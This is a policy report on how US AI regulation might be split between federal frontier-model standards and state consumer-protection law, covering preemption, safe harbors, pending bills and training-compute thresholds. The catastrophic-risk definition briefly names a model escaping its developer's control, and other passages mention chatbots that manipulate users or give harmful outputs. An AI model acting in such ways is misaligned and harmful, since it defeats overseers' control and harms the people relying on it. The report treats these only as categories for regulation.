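# Dividing AI regulation between federal frontier-model standards and state consumer protection, with negotiated safe harbors

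## Federal and state authority over AI: the terms and the position in December 2026

In the United States, both Congress and the state legislatures can regulate companies that build or sell artificial intelligence. Congress relies on its constitutional power over interstate commerce, and the states on their general power to protect the health, safety and welfare of their residents. As of December 5, 2026, Congress has enacted no statute on the safety of the most capable AI models, but California, New York and Illinois have. Every state also has a general consumer protection law, which applies to AI companies as it does to other businesses.

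The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Only a handful of them concern the most capable models. Technology companies want one national rulebook instead of differing state laws. Many consumer and AI safety groups fear that a weak federal law would override stronger state ones. Their dispute depends on a few legal terms.

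### The terms

A *frontier model* is one of the largest general-purpose AI models. Most US texts set the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations used in training, the process in which a model learns from data. A home computer performing a trillion operations a second would need about three million years to do that many. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July, adds to the definition that the model must learn from a broad data set and adapt to a wide range of tasks. A very large model that can answer history questions and repair a spreadsheet fits this description, but a bank's fraud detector does not, however much computing went into training it, because it does only one job.

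Frontier laws aim at *catastrophic risk*. The July bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared current state bills and found similar thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that talks a pensioner into a bad investment falls far outside that definition, though its maker may still have broken a state consumer law.

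*Preemption* is the displacement of state law by federal law on the same subject. The Constitution makes valid federal statutes supreme over state ones, so Congress can bar the states from regulating a field that it has the power to regulate. It did this for airline fares in 1978, so the Ohio legislature, for example, cannot cap ticket prices. Usually the statute lists the state laws it displaces. If it does not, a court may still find that a state law conflicts with the federal one and is therefore invalid, which lawyers call implied preemption.

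A federal rule can be a *floor* or a *ceiling*. The federal minimum wage is a floor because states may require employers to pay more. The federal rule for the nutrition panel on a cereal box is a ceiling because it fixes the panel's contents, and no state may require an extra line.

Floors are easy to apply to numerical rules such as minimum wages, but safety rules are harder to rank. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Great American AI Act (GAAIA), the draft that led to the July bill, would have given developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, while New York and Illinois set 72 hours. The state deadline is stricter, but the draft's definition of a reportable incident was broader than the states' in some respects and narrower in others, so a court or an agency would have had to decide which law protected people more. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy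 Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the same problem for the bills now under discussion, where it matters a good deal who makes that judgment.

A *savings clause* lists the state laws that a federal statute leaves in force. For example, the federal statute that fixes the nutrition panel on a cereal box has a savings clause for warnings about the safety of a food, so a state that cannot redesign the panel can still require a warning beside it. In AI bills, the most important item in such a clause is usually *generally applicable law*, meaning law that binds everyone and does not single out AI, such as a ban on fraud.

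A *safe harbor* exempts a company from specified liability or duties if it meets stated conditions. For example, under federal copyright law, a website that hosts users' videos owes no damages when a user uploads a pirated film, provided that the site promptly removes the film after the copyright owner complains and meets several other conditions.

That condition separates a safe harbor from ordinary preemption. If Congress preempts a state duty outright, every company escapes it, including one that breaks the federal rules, whereas a safe harbor exempts only a company that complies with them. A federal safe harbor against state duties is still a limited kind of preemption, because the state can no longer enforce its law against a company that qualifies.

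A *state attorney general* is a state's chief legal officer, whom voters elect in most states. Much of the office's consumer work relies on a *UDAP law*, a state statute against unfair or deceptive acts or practices. When a used-car dealer winds back odometers, the attorney general can investigate, sue, and ask a court for penalties, refunds to the buyers and an order to stop. The same statute would apply to a company that sold a chatbot as a licensed therapist, even if the statute does not mention artificial intelligence.

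### The proposed settlement

The settlement would divide regulation mainly by the kind of harm. The federal government would set the standards for frontier models, deciding which developers they bind, which incidents a developer must report, and who checks its safety plans. The states would keep their consumer protection laws, and their attorneys general would continue to enforce them against AI companies of every size. A company that met the federal standards would receive defined protection from overlapping state duties, so it would not have to write a second safety plan or report the same incident on several forms. This protection would not cover suits over deceptive advertising.

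The July version of the FRONTIER Act already contains much of this division. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill displaces state law only on the catastrophic-risk issues that the federal framework addresses, and leaves intact state authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and procurement. The bill still lacks a safe harbor. In the office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bar on new state duties is not conditional on a developer's compliance with the federal ones. A negotiated safe harbor would add that condition.

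### Timeline, July 2025 to December 2026

- July 1, 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A five-year compromise has already failed to save it.
- September 2025: Governor Gavin Newsom of California signs SB 53, which requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety plans. A year earlier Newsom vetoed a heavier bill, SB 1047.
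- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a law similar to California's. On December 11 President Trump signs Executive Order 14365, which directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.
- March 20, 2026: The White House publishes a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would preempt state AI laws.
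- May 2026: Illinois lawmakers pass SB 315, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* records. It resembles the California and New York laws but makes outside audits compulsory.
- June 4, 2026: Obernolte and Trahan release GAAIA as a discussion draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) takes its headline from the most disputed clause.
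- July 23, 2026: The same two members introduce the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with narrower preemption.
- September 2026: Senators of both parties discuss AI safety legislation, with no date for a vote.
- November 19, 2026: Trahan publishes a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act under which stronger state laws survive. On the same day Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer release an outline of the SAFE AI Act.
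- December 4, 2026: By this date the SAFE AI Act exists as a discussion draft, and Sen. Adam Schiff of California has put forward the MONITOR Act.

Illinois was the last of the three states to act. Its SB 315 was still awaiting the governor's signature in June, when the Future of Privacy Forum compared it with GAAIA. By July, Trahan's office was listing it with SB 53 and RAISE among the state "frontier-safety statutes" targeted by the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause. The three laws are similar. According to CSIS, the more demanding state proposals failed, and those that passed mostly required developers to write down and publish what the leading ones already did. This similarity makes a federal version easier to draft, since Congress would be choosing among variants of one design.

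Senators put forward several AI proposals in September but made little progress on them. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported on September 15 that Sens. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, covered that bill, Kennedy's, and a proposal from Sen. Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, and reported that senators said none of them was moving. On September 16 a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Sense Media asked the Senate's leaders for a strong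 federal floor and for the states' right to go beyond it, in a letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the House over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### Where the bills stand

None of the federal bills is law, and neither chamber has passed any of them.

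| Bill | Lead sponsors | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on state frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Discussion draft of June 4; its frontier provisions became the FRONTIER Act | Displaces state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July version (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | In House committee; Trahan is rewriting it | Bars new state duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
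| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Trahan (D) | Summary public since November 19; no full text as of November 29 | Stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | New Senate bill | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) | Discussion draft | Stronger state laws survive |

H.R. 9925 had six sponsors, three from each party. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action since the day the bill was introduced and referred to two House committees. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the three newest texts share a basic plan, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would evaluate advanced models and the government could block dangerous ones. The texts vary in strictness. MONITOR would require approval before release, SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies, and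 the revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

The leading proposals on preemption reversed direction in the second half of 2026. In July Trahan was offering developers "a single, clear national standard to build on" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). By November she was proposing "floor preemption", under which a federal law displaces weaker state laws but leaves stronger ones in place. Jacobs likewise called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says their conversations continue. The SAFE AI Act, which Maloy sponsors, is therefore the only one of the three proposals with a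 Republican sponsor.

The change matters to companies because a developer that complied with any of the three new bills would still have to meet any requirements in California, New York or Illinois law that go beyond the federal rule. Broadband Breakfast asks whether a floor leaves the industry "with the same patchwork it has now", and for these extra state duties the answer appears to be close to yes. A safe harbor is one way to give companies some relief without returning to the ceiling that the July bill would have set in its three subjects.

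The executive branch has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. After the December 2025 order, the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, voted 2 to 0 on July 1, 2026 to seek comment on a policy statement. Under the statement, a law such as Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast notes that none of these actions is a statute. No court has settled the question either. Colorado replaced its 2024 law in May 2026, before any judge had ruled on the suits against it by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

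The federal government does exercise some oversight of frontier developers. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's approval requirement as in effect formalizing what the Trump administration already does. They also report that SI Force, the White House task force on advanced AI, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. A later president could drop such arrangements without asking Congress.

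The 119th Congress ends in four weeks, on January 3, 2027. Any of these bills that has not passed both chambers by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

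## Choosing which subjects are federal and which stay with the states

Whoever reintroduces these bills in 2027 will have to decide which subjects to make federal. The Constitution leaves most of that choice to Congress, which can regulate almost any product that companies sell across state lines. But under Supreme Court precedent, Congress may not forbid the states to legislate in a field unless it also regulates the private companies in that field, as Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) note in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*

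### Tests for assigning a subject

Fu and Phillips-Robins start from a rule, favored by many economists, that each subject should go to the most local government that can manage it and that bears the full effects of its own policy. Applying this rule involves five tests.

One test is whether the harm crosses state lines. If a model trained in California helps someone make a pathogen, most of the victims may live elsewhere, so California would pay for a precaution that mainly protects other people. This test can't settle much on its own, because companies sell nearly every AI product nationally. *AI Federalism* (Bullock 2025), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, gives airport noise as an example of a problem that belongs to both levels of government, because the planes fly between states but the noise affects people who live near the airport.

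Another consideration is whether the work needs classified information or scarce technical staff. An official can't judge whether a model's answer would help a weapons maker without knowing which steps the government keeps secret, but can show that an advertisement was false using only the advertisement and the product.

Conflicting state rules matter most when they would force a company to build separate products. If one state requires a chatbot to store conversations and another forbids it, the company needs two chatbots. Rules that merely differ, such as two states requiring the same safety plan on different forms, create paperwork but don't require separate products. Fu and Phillips-Robins add that the market must be truly national, with savings from scale that outweigh the benefits of local choice. Frontier models meet this condition because a developer spends heavily on training once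 and then serves each extra customer cheaply.

Some harms, though, are local and visible to local officials. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) opens with Portland, Oregon, which restricts private businesses' use of facial recognition in places open to the public. State attorneys general also see a good deal of AI harm. In November 2025 a bipartisan group of them warned Congress about AI scams, "delusional" chatbot outputs that endanger mental health, and tools that engage children inappropriately, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). The attorneys general feared that broad preemption would stop states from responding quickly.

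The remaining test is whether state experimentation is still more useful than a uniform rule. While nobody knows which rule works, states trying different rules can learn more than a single national regulator can. That advantage shrinks as evidence comes in and companies build their procedures around existing rules. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that, historically, the best time for Congress to act has been after conflicting state laws began to multiply but before they became entrenched.

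When the tests disagree, secrecy and scarce staff should probably count most. States can reduce conflicts between their laws by copying one another, as New York and Illinois largely copied California on frontier models, but they can't get classified intelligence that way.

### Four places to draw the line

Drafters of a federal statute cannot rerun five tests for every state law, so they need a line that companies and courts can apply. The most popular one separates developing a model from deploying it, which means releasing it or building products on it. Thierer (2025), a fellow at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, recommended a version of it to a House subcommittee, and GAAIA used it. The Federal Power Act of 1935 drew a similar line in electricity, giving the federal government authority over wholesale trade between states and leaving retail sales to the states.

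Frontier safety laws are hard to divide between development and deployment. Kraus (2026), in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, observes that California's SB 53 regulates development when it requires a safety plan and deployment when it requires incident reports. Preempting state regulation of development could therefore displace the safety plan requirement and leave the incident reports, although both serve the same purpose. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* adds that the line is also unclear when a state requires a bias audit of training data before a model's release, or when AI agents keep adjusting their own parameters while customers use them.

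Commentators disagree about how many state laws GAAIA would displace. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argued that it would displace any law that companies could satisfy only by changing how they develop AI, even if the law's text referred to deployment. Bullock's examples included a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and Colorado's new AI law. State chatbot laws for children might also be displaced. A newsletter essay, *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, answers that the draft covered the development of *models*, the trained sets of numbers, and not of the *systems* that companies build around them. Idaho's chatbot law, for instance, requires disclosures, a protocol for suicidal users and protections for minors. An operator can provide all of these with filters, account settings and human review, without retraining the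 model.

The essay's reading fits the draft's definitions better and would leave most state AI law alone. The essay also concedes that parts of California's training-data law do regulate model development. Bullock's worry remains for the harder case of a state duty that filters cannot meet in practice.

Drafters could instead sort by type of risk, with catastrophic harms on the federal side. Nuclear regulation is divided roughly this way. Courts have read the Atomic Energy Act to displace state laws on building and operating reactors and laws "motivated by radiological concerns", as Bullock notes, while many other state laws on nuclear plants survive. The difficulty is deciding what counts as catastrophic. If a model helped criminals shut down a hospital network and caused $300 million in damage, the harm would fall below the July FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold, although the safeguard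 that failed may be the same one that would stop a far larger attack. A chatbot flaw that contributed to 60 suicides in 30 states would be a national problem, but it would also stay with the states because the deaths would not form a single incident of a listed kind.

Dividing authority by type of company would make the largest developers a federal responsibility and leave other firms to the states. This is simple to administer, since only a few companies train frontier models. But those companies also sell chatbots to teenagers and software to employers. If they were exempt from all state law, a state could sue a start-up over a misleading advertisement but not OpenAI over the same one. A small company with a specialized biology model would be regulated by a state that has no means of assessing the hazard.

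The July FRONTIER Act divides authority mainly by regulatory function, since it bars new state duties only on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast notes that the act also preserves state rules for deployers and users. A line drawn purely by function can miss stricter state rules. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe a New York bill that would have barred the release of models posing "unreasonable" risks of deadly or costly incidents. A release ban is not a disclosure, an audit or a report, so states could still impose one even though they could not add those milder duties.

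Combining the lines avoids some of these errors. Congress could displace only those state duties that bind a frontier developer, concern catastrophic risk, and require disclosure, an audit or a report. Trahan's office describes the July bill in nearly those terms. Each added condition preserves more state law but leaves companies with more state duties to track.

### The case for one national rulebook

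The camps still disagreed in early December 2026, when a Utah lawmaker, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate offered competing views on a panel, Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

The industry argues that differing state laws are costly. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) notes that 40 states enacted at least one AI law in 2025. CCIA argues that if states keep adding two or three a year, developers will have to build different versions for different states, and a consulting firm with offices in California and Texas may be unable to use one AI tool in both. Companies would then delay releases and invest less, and fear of a lawsuit in one large state could keep a product off the market nationwide. CCIA estimates that preemption would gain the federal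 government about $600 billion through 2035.

CCIA gets $561 billion of that sum by taking a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise US output by 1.5% by 2035 and crediting the tax revenue from the entire gain to preemption. That would be right only if AI added nothing to growth under existing state laws. For the other $39 billion, CCIA assumes that uniform rules would raise AI use among federal contractors by 20%.

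The number of state laws also overstates the conflict. Fu and Phillips-Robins categorized the 107 AI laws that 41 states passed in 2024. Twenty-two states banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery, 17 restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure, and 16 set up bodies to study the technology. Few such laws would make a developer build a second product. Later laws may be more demanding. Broadband Breakfast reports that CCIA, warning of fragmentation, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, and that the governor signed it.

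Thierer's argument is more about who decides. "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation," he told the subcommittee. A company that cannot afford to leave California will follow California's rule everywhere, so Texans live under a law they did not vote for. States that prefer lighter regulation cannot test it either, because companies already comply with the strictest version.

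Congress has acted on this kind of complaint before. Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food, and less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a federal statute that displaced it. Fu and Phillips-Robins identify three conditions in that case: a state had adopted a rule that was out of line with other states' rules, experts thought it misguided, and about half the states were considering similar ones. Colorado's 2024 AI Act arguably met the first two conditions, but by September 2025 no other state had followed it.

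Thierer would still leave much to the states, including enforcing their generally applicable laws against harm that has already happened and making their own choices about AI in policing, schools and elections. But existing laws may not be enough. According to Just Security, AI companies sued over suicides argue that a chatbot is a service, so product liability law does not apply, and that they owe no duty of care to users who seek therapy from it. If judges agree, only a new statute could fill the gap, and a ban on AI-specific state laws would prevent states from passing one.

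### The case for state primacy

Writing for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, Alvarez (2025) argues in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that Congress should set only a floor and can copy state policies that work. States tried different approaches while Congress did not act. Utah set up supervised trials with relaxed rules, while New Hampshire and Oregon banned the police from using real-time biometric surveillance in public without a warrant. State legislators who opposed GAAIA said they had spent years trying to address the harms of social media and did not want Congress to restrict them for three years while a faster technology spread.

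However, state experiments produce evidence only if the laws take effect. Before Colorado's 2024 AI law took effect, the state delayed it and then replaced it with a lighter, notice-based one, so nobody learned whether the original law's impact assessments would have reduced discrimination.

Alvarez responds to complaints about a patchwork by arguing that industry helped create it when it opposed federal privacy bills that would have set one standard. If state AI laws do conflict, Congress will feel pressure to intervene, as it did when courts in the 1990s disagreed about the liability of online platforms. This argument assumes that Congress can still respond, and Bullock, who shares much of Alvarez's view, concedes that polarization makes piecemeal preemption harder to pass now than in the 20th century.

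The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has concentrated on who has the power to preempt. In Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI*, its director, Alan Butler, argued that the Federal Communications Commission cannot impose a disclosure standard on AI companies because its authority covers only certain communications providers. That is a good argument against the executive branch, but Congress could enact the same standard by statute. EPIC would have to oppose a statute for its content, and it wants stronger protection than some states provide. It complained that Colorado's rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

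### The case for going issue by issue

Bullock's 2025 essay argues that Congress should preempt only narrow, well-understood categories of state AI law, and only after it has decided on a federal policy for them. A bill that sets transparency and whistleblower rules, for instance, would displace only the state rules on those two subjects. Bullock opposes giving the whole field to either the federal government or the states, and compares AI to electricity. No one living a few years after electric power arrived could have divided authority over it sensibly. A ban on state electricity rules at that stage would have left the federal government licensing electricians and deciding which towns should bury their power lines. Bullock also wants preemption to expire quickly and suggests about two years, noting in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not existed three years earlier.

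Bullock accepts that this approach will let some bad state laws take effect before Congress acts on them. Early rules can also shape an industry in ways that are hard to undo. Bullock answers that a bad state law strengthens the case for preempting it, as criticism of Colorado's law did.

The same author makes a strong case for federal action on frontier safety, arguing that AI may soon pose very serious national security problems, possibly within two years. Serious regulation would then be necessary, and only the federal government has the staff, money and constitutional role to carry it out. An agency cannot acquire that competence in days or months, so the federal government should start now. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) also recommends building the capacity to act later, while avoiding overregulation in the short term.

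States can lack the powers they need to oversee AI companies effectively. Illinois requires outside audits, but the AI company pays its own auditor, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules on conflicts of interest. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient. GAAIA would have let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI center, license auditors and revoke their licenses, with $100 million a year in funding. In California, xAI complied with SB 53 by publishing a bare outline of a safety plan, and the state has no realistic way to demand more.

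Skeptics point to the federal government's record. The Technology Policy Institute's *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development* describes how the government renamed its AI Safety Institute as CAISI and turned it away from safety evaluation. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, says in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that for years the government lacked the staff, mandate and technical capacity to foresee AI trends. Bullock concedes that the Commerce Department might administer GAAIA poorly at first, but would still create the legal powers so they are available when officials want to use them.

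Federal officials already intervene without such a law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Brookings' *Congress Must Pass a New Federal Law on AI Governance* warns that a new statute would achieve little if the executive branch could keep bypassing it this way.

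The capacity argument supports a federal law on frontier models but does not by itself support displacing state laws, since CAISI could hire experts while SB 53 stayed in force. Bullock drew that distinction in July 2026, praising GAAIA's federal program but judging the draft harmful overall because of its preemption clause.

### The White House allocation

The White House's four-page *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) proposes a complete division of subjects between the federal government and the states. States could not regulate AI development, "unduly burden" the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it, or penalize a developer for a third party's unlawful conduct with its model. They would keep their generally applicable laws, including those on children, fraud and consumer protection. They would also keep control over data center zoning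 and their own use of AI.

The White House's proposal would end state regulation of frontier safety without putting a federal rule in its place. The White House asks Congress for age checks, parental controls and features that reduce sexual exploitation and self-harm among minors. It also wants national security agencies to be able to understand frontier models. But it proposes no safety standard for frontier developers and opposes any new federal rulemaking body, a position that R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* endorses.

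The states' share is also less certain than it looks. Kraus notes that "general applicability" may cover only laws that reach AI incidentally, which would expose child safety laws written for chatbots to preemption. President Trump's December 2025 executive order had said the framework must not propose preempting state child safety laws. Just Security finds a similar ambiguity in state laws that require bias audits of automated hiring tools. Such a law rests on a general ban on discrimination, but its text singles out AI. Courts that apply an "undue burden" test to interstate commerce weigh the burden against the local benefit, but the White House version of the test omits the benefit.

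### Older divisions of labor

California set the first US limits on car emissions in the early 1960s. Carmakers opposed them, then argued that smoggy Los Angeles was a special case. When New York and Pennsylvania began considering limits, the industry asked for a national standard. In 1967 Congress overrode state emissions rules but let only California seek a waiver to set its own. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the industry could tolerate two standards but not more.

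Alvarez cites this as a model of a federal floor with stronger state law above it. It is narrower than that, because other states may adopt California's standards but not write their own. It is also fragile. Alvarez wrote in late 2025 that California's clean car and truck programs had a federal waiver until recently. A similar AI statute would let one state, most plausibly California, go beyond the federal standard for frontier models, so companies would face at most two sets of rules. The statute would need to say when a federal agency may refuse or withdraw the waiver. Otherwise, the stricter standard would last only while the administration in office supported it.

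The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 appeals to all three camps. Thierer cites it as a successful national policy, and Alvarez and Bullock cite it because it was narrow. Congress temporarily barred state taxes on internet access, an easily identified activity. A ban on state laws "regulating the internet" would have been closer to the AI moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025. Congress kept renewing the tax ban and made it permanent in 2016, so states that accept a temporary preemption of AI laws should expect pressure to extend it.

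Congress can also set a federal standard and let states help enforce it, as it did with food labels. In the late 1980s, manufacturers wanted Congress to preempt state labeling laws, while state leaders feared weak federal rules and distant enforcement. As a compromise, Congress wrote strict rules that states could enforce but not change.

### Six subjects sorted

The table applies the five tests to six subjects. Its answers are judgments, and several could change with the technology.

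| Subject | Harm crosses state lines | Needs secrets or scarce staff | Conflicting rules would split the product | Visible to local officials | Experiment still useful | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon assistance | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Little | Federal |
| Theft of model weights | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No | Little | Federal |
| Deceptive chatbot marketing | Often | No | Rarely | Yes | Some | State |
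| Child safety | Often | No | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | State, above a federal minimum |
| Hiring algorithms | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | State |
| Training-data disclosure | Yes | No | Rarely | No | Yes | State until Congress sets a rule |

Bioweapon assistance is the easiest subject to assign to the federal government. A developer trains one set of safeguards into a model that people use everywhere, and testers may need classified knowledge to tell whether those safeguards work. State criminal law would still apply to an attacker.

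Model weights are the trained numbers that make up a model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A thief may work for a foreign government, and no state has an intelligence service to warn of that. The federal government should therefore set the security requirements for weights, though a state could still prosecute an employee who stole them.

Deceptive marketing stays with the states even when an advertisement runs nationally. An honest advertisement is lawful in every state, so enforcement by 50 states does not require companies to build a different product for each. The newsletter essay *Federal AI Preemption Sounds Simple But the Exceptions Won't Be* reports that the attorneys general of Connecticut, Oregon and New Jersey have already advised that existing state law covers AI.

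Child safety is harder to assign. Families complain to local officials, and nobody yet knows which protections work best, which both favor state rules. But a chatbot company might face incompatible state rules on checking users' ages, and children in states without a law need protection too. A federal minimum that lets states set stronger rules fits these facts, and Congress could settle specific conflicts, such as over the method of age checks, if they arise.

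The camps disagree more sharply about hiring algorithms. Thierer would displace state requirements for audits and impact assessments and rely on discrimination suits after the fact. But rejected applicants seldom learn what the software did, so lawsuits alone will miss many cases. States can regulate the employers that use these tools. If states impose incompatible duties on vendors that sell the tools nationwide, Congress could displace only those duties.

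Training-data disclosure is the hardest of the six subjects to assign. California began requiring it in 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). A single national rule makes sense because disclosure concerns model development on almost any reading, and a developer has the same training data to describe in every state. But disclosure requires no classified information, a company can publish one document that satisfies several states, and the July FRONTIER Act's transparency duties concern catastrophic risk, not copyright or privacy. Under Bullock's principle that preemption should match federal policy, California's law should stand until Congress writes a training-data disclosure rule.

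## Deciding which models and companies the federal standards cover

If Congress makes bioweapon assistance and the theft of model weights federal subjects, its statute must specify which companies' models it covers. SB 53, RAISE, Illinois's SB 315, GAAIA and the July FRONTIER Act all use a threshold of 10^26 training operations. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

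### Why lawmakers count operations

An operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A language model has billions of parameters, also called weights. In training, computers feed the model text in fragments called tokens, calculate its prediction of the next token, compare that with the real text, and change the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They do this trillions of times. The number of operations therefore measures how much work the chips did, and only indirectly what the model learned.

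Lawmakers accepted computing as an indirect measure because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists, whereas a developer has to plan its computing months ahead. If a company rents 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice, it will reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The company knows this before it starts, and the owner of the data center could check it afterward from the rental records, without seeing the training data or the model's design.

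SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider these advantages when it reviews the law's definitions. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the review must cover whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

The threshold also limited the law to a few firms, which mattered politically. Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the July bill, said it focused only on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The figure of 10^26 operations predates all of these bills. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it as a reporting threshold, and state legislators kept it after President Trump revoked the order in January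 2025.

### Working out a model's total

Engineers can estimate the total from two numbers. Each time a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to change the parameters afterward takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. This gives a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

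Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations, which is 10% below the threshold.

Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the rule should count only these active parameters. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in December 2024 that its V3 model had 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion were active for any token, and that it had trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 training operations. Counting all 671 billion would overstate the total about 18 times, at 6 × 10^25.

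Training usually continues after this first stage. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The U.S. House of Representatives bill counts "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification" along with the original run. If the developer of the 500-billion-parameter model uses another 2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and the model crosses the threshold. A model can also cross the threshold after its release if the developer keeps training it.

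The bill's wording leaves some cases unclear. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing goes into generating the model's attempts at a task, and the bill does not specify whether this counts or only the computing used to adjust the model afterward. The bill also counts the "original training run" without specifying who must have carried it out. If a university laboratory spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning an open model that a company trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the definition, read literally, may make the laboratory a frontier developer. The European Commission's guidelines avoid this by treating someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computing. A similar rule in the bill would fix the second problem.

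Distillation creates the opposite problem. A developer can train a small model on a large one's answers, and the small model picks up much of the large one's ability. If the large model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and the small one 2 × 10^25, only the large one is a frontier model under the July bill. New York's legislature had anticipated this in the version of RAISE it first passed, in June 2025, which covered models distilled from a frontier model if their computing cost exceeded $5 million.

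### The three tiers of developer

The July bill classifies companies as well as models. Any entity that has trained a frontier model, or begun to train one, is a frontier developer. It becomes a *large* frontier developer if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The thresholds for a *very large* frontier developer are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. The bill applies these tests on the first day of every month. Duties increase with each tier, from transparency reports at the bottom to continuous outside assessment at the top.

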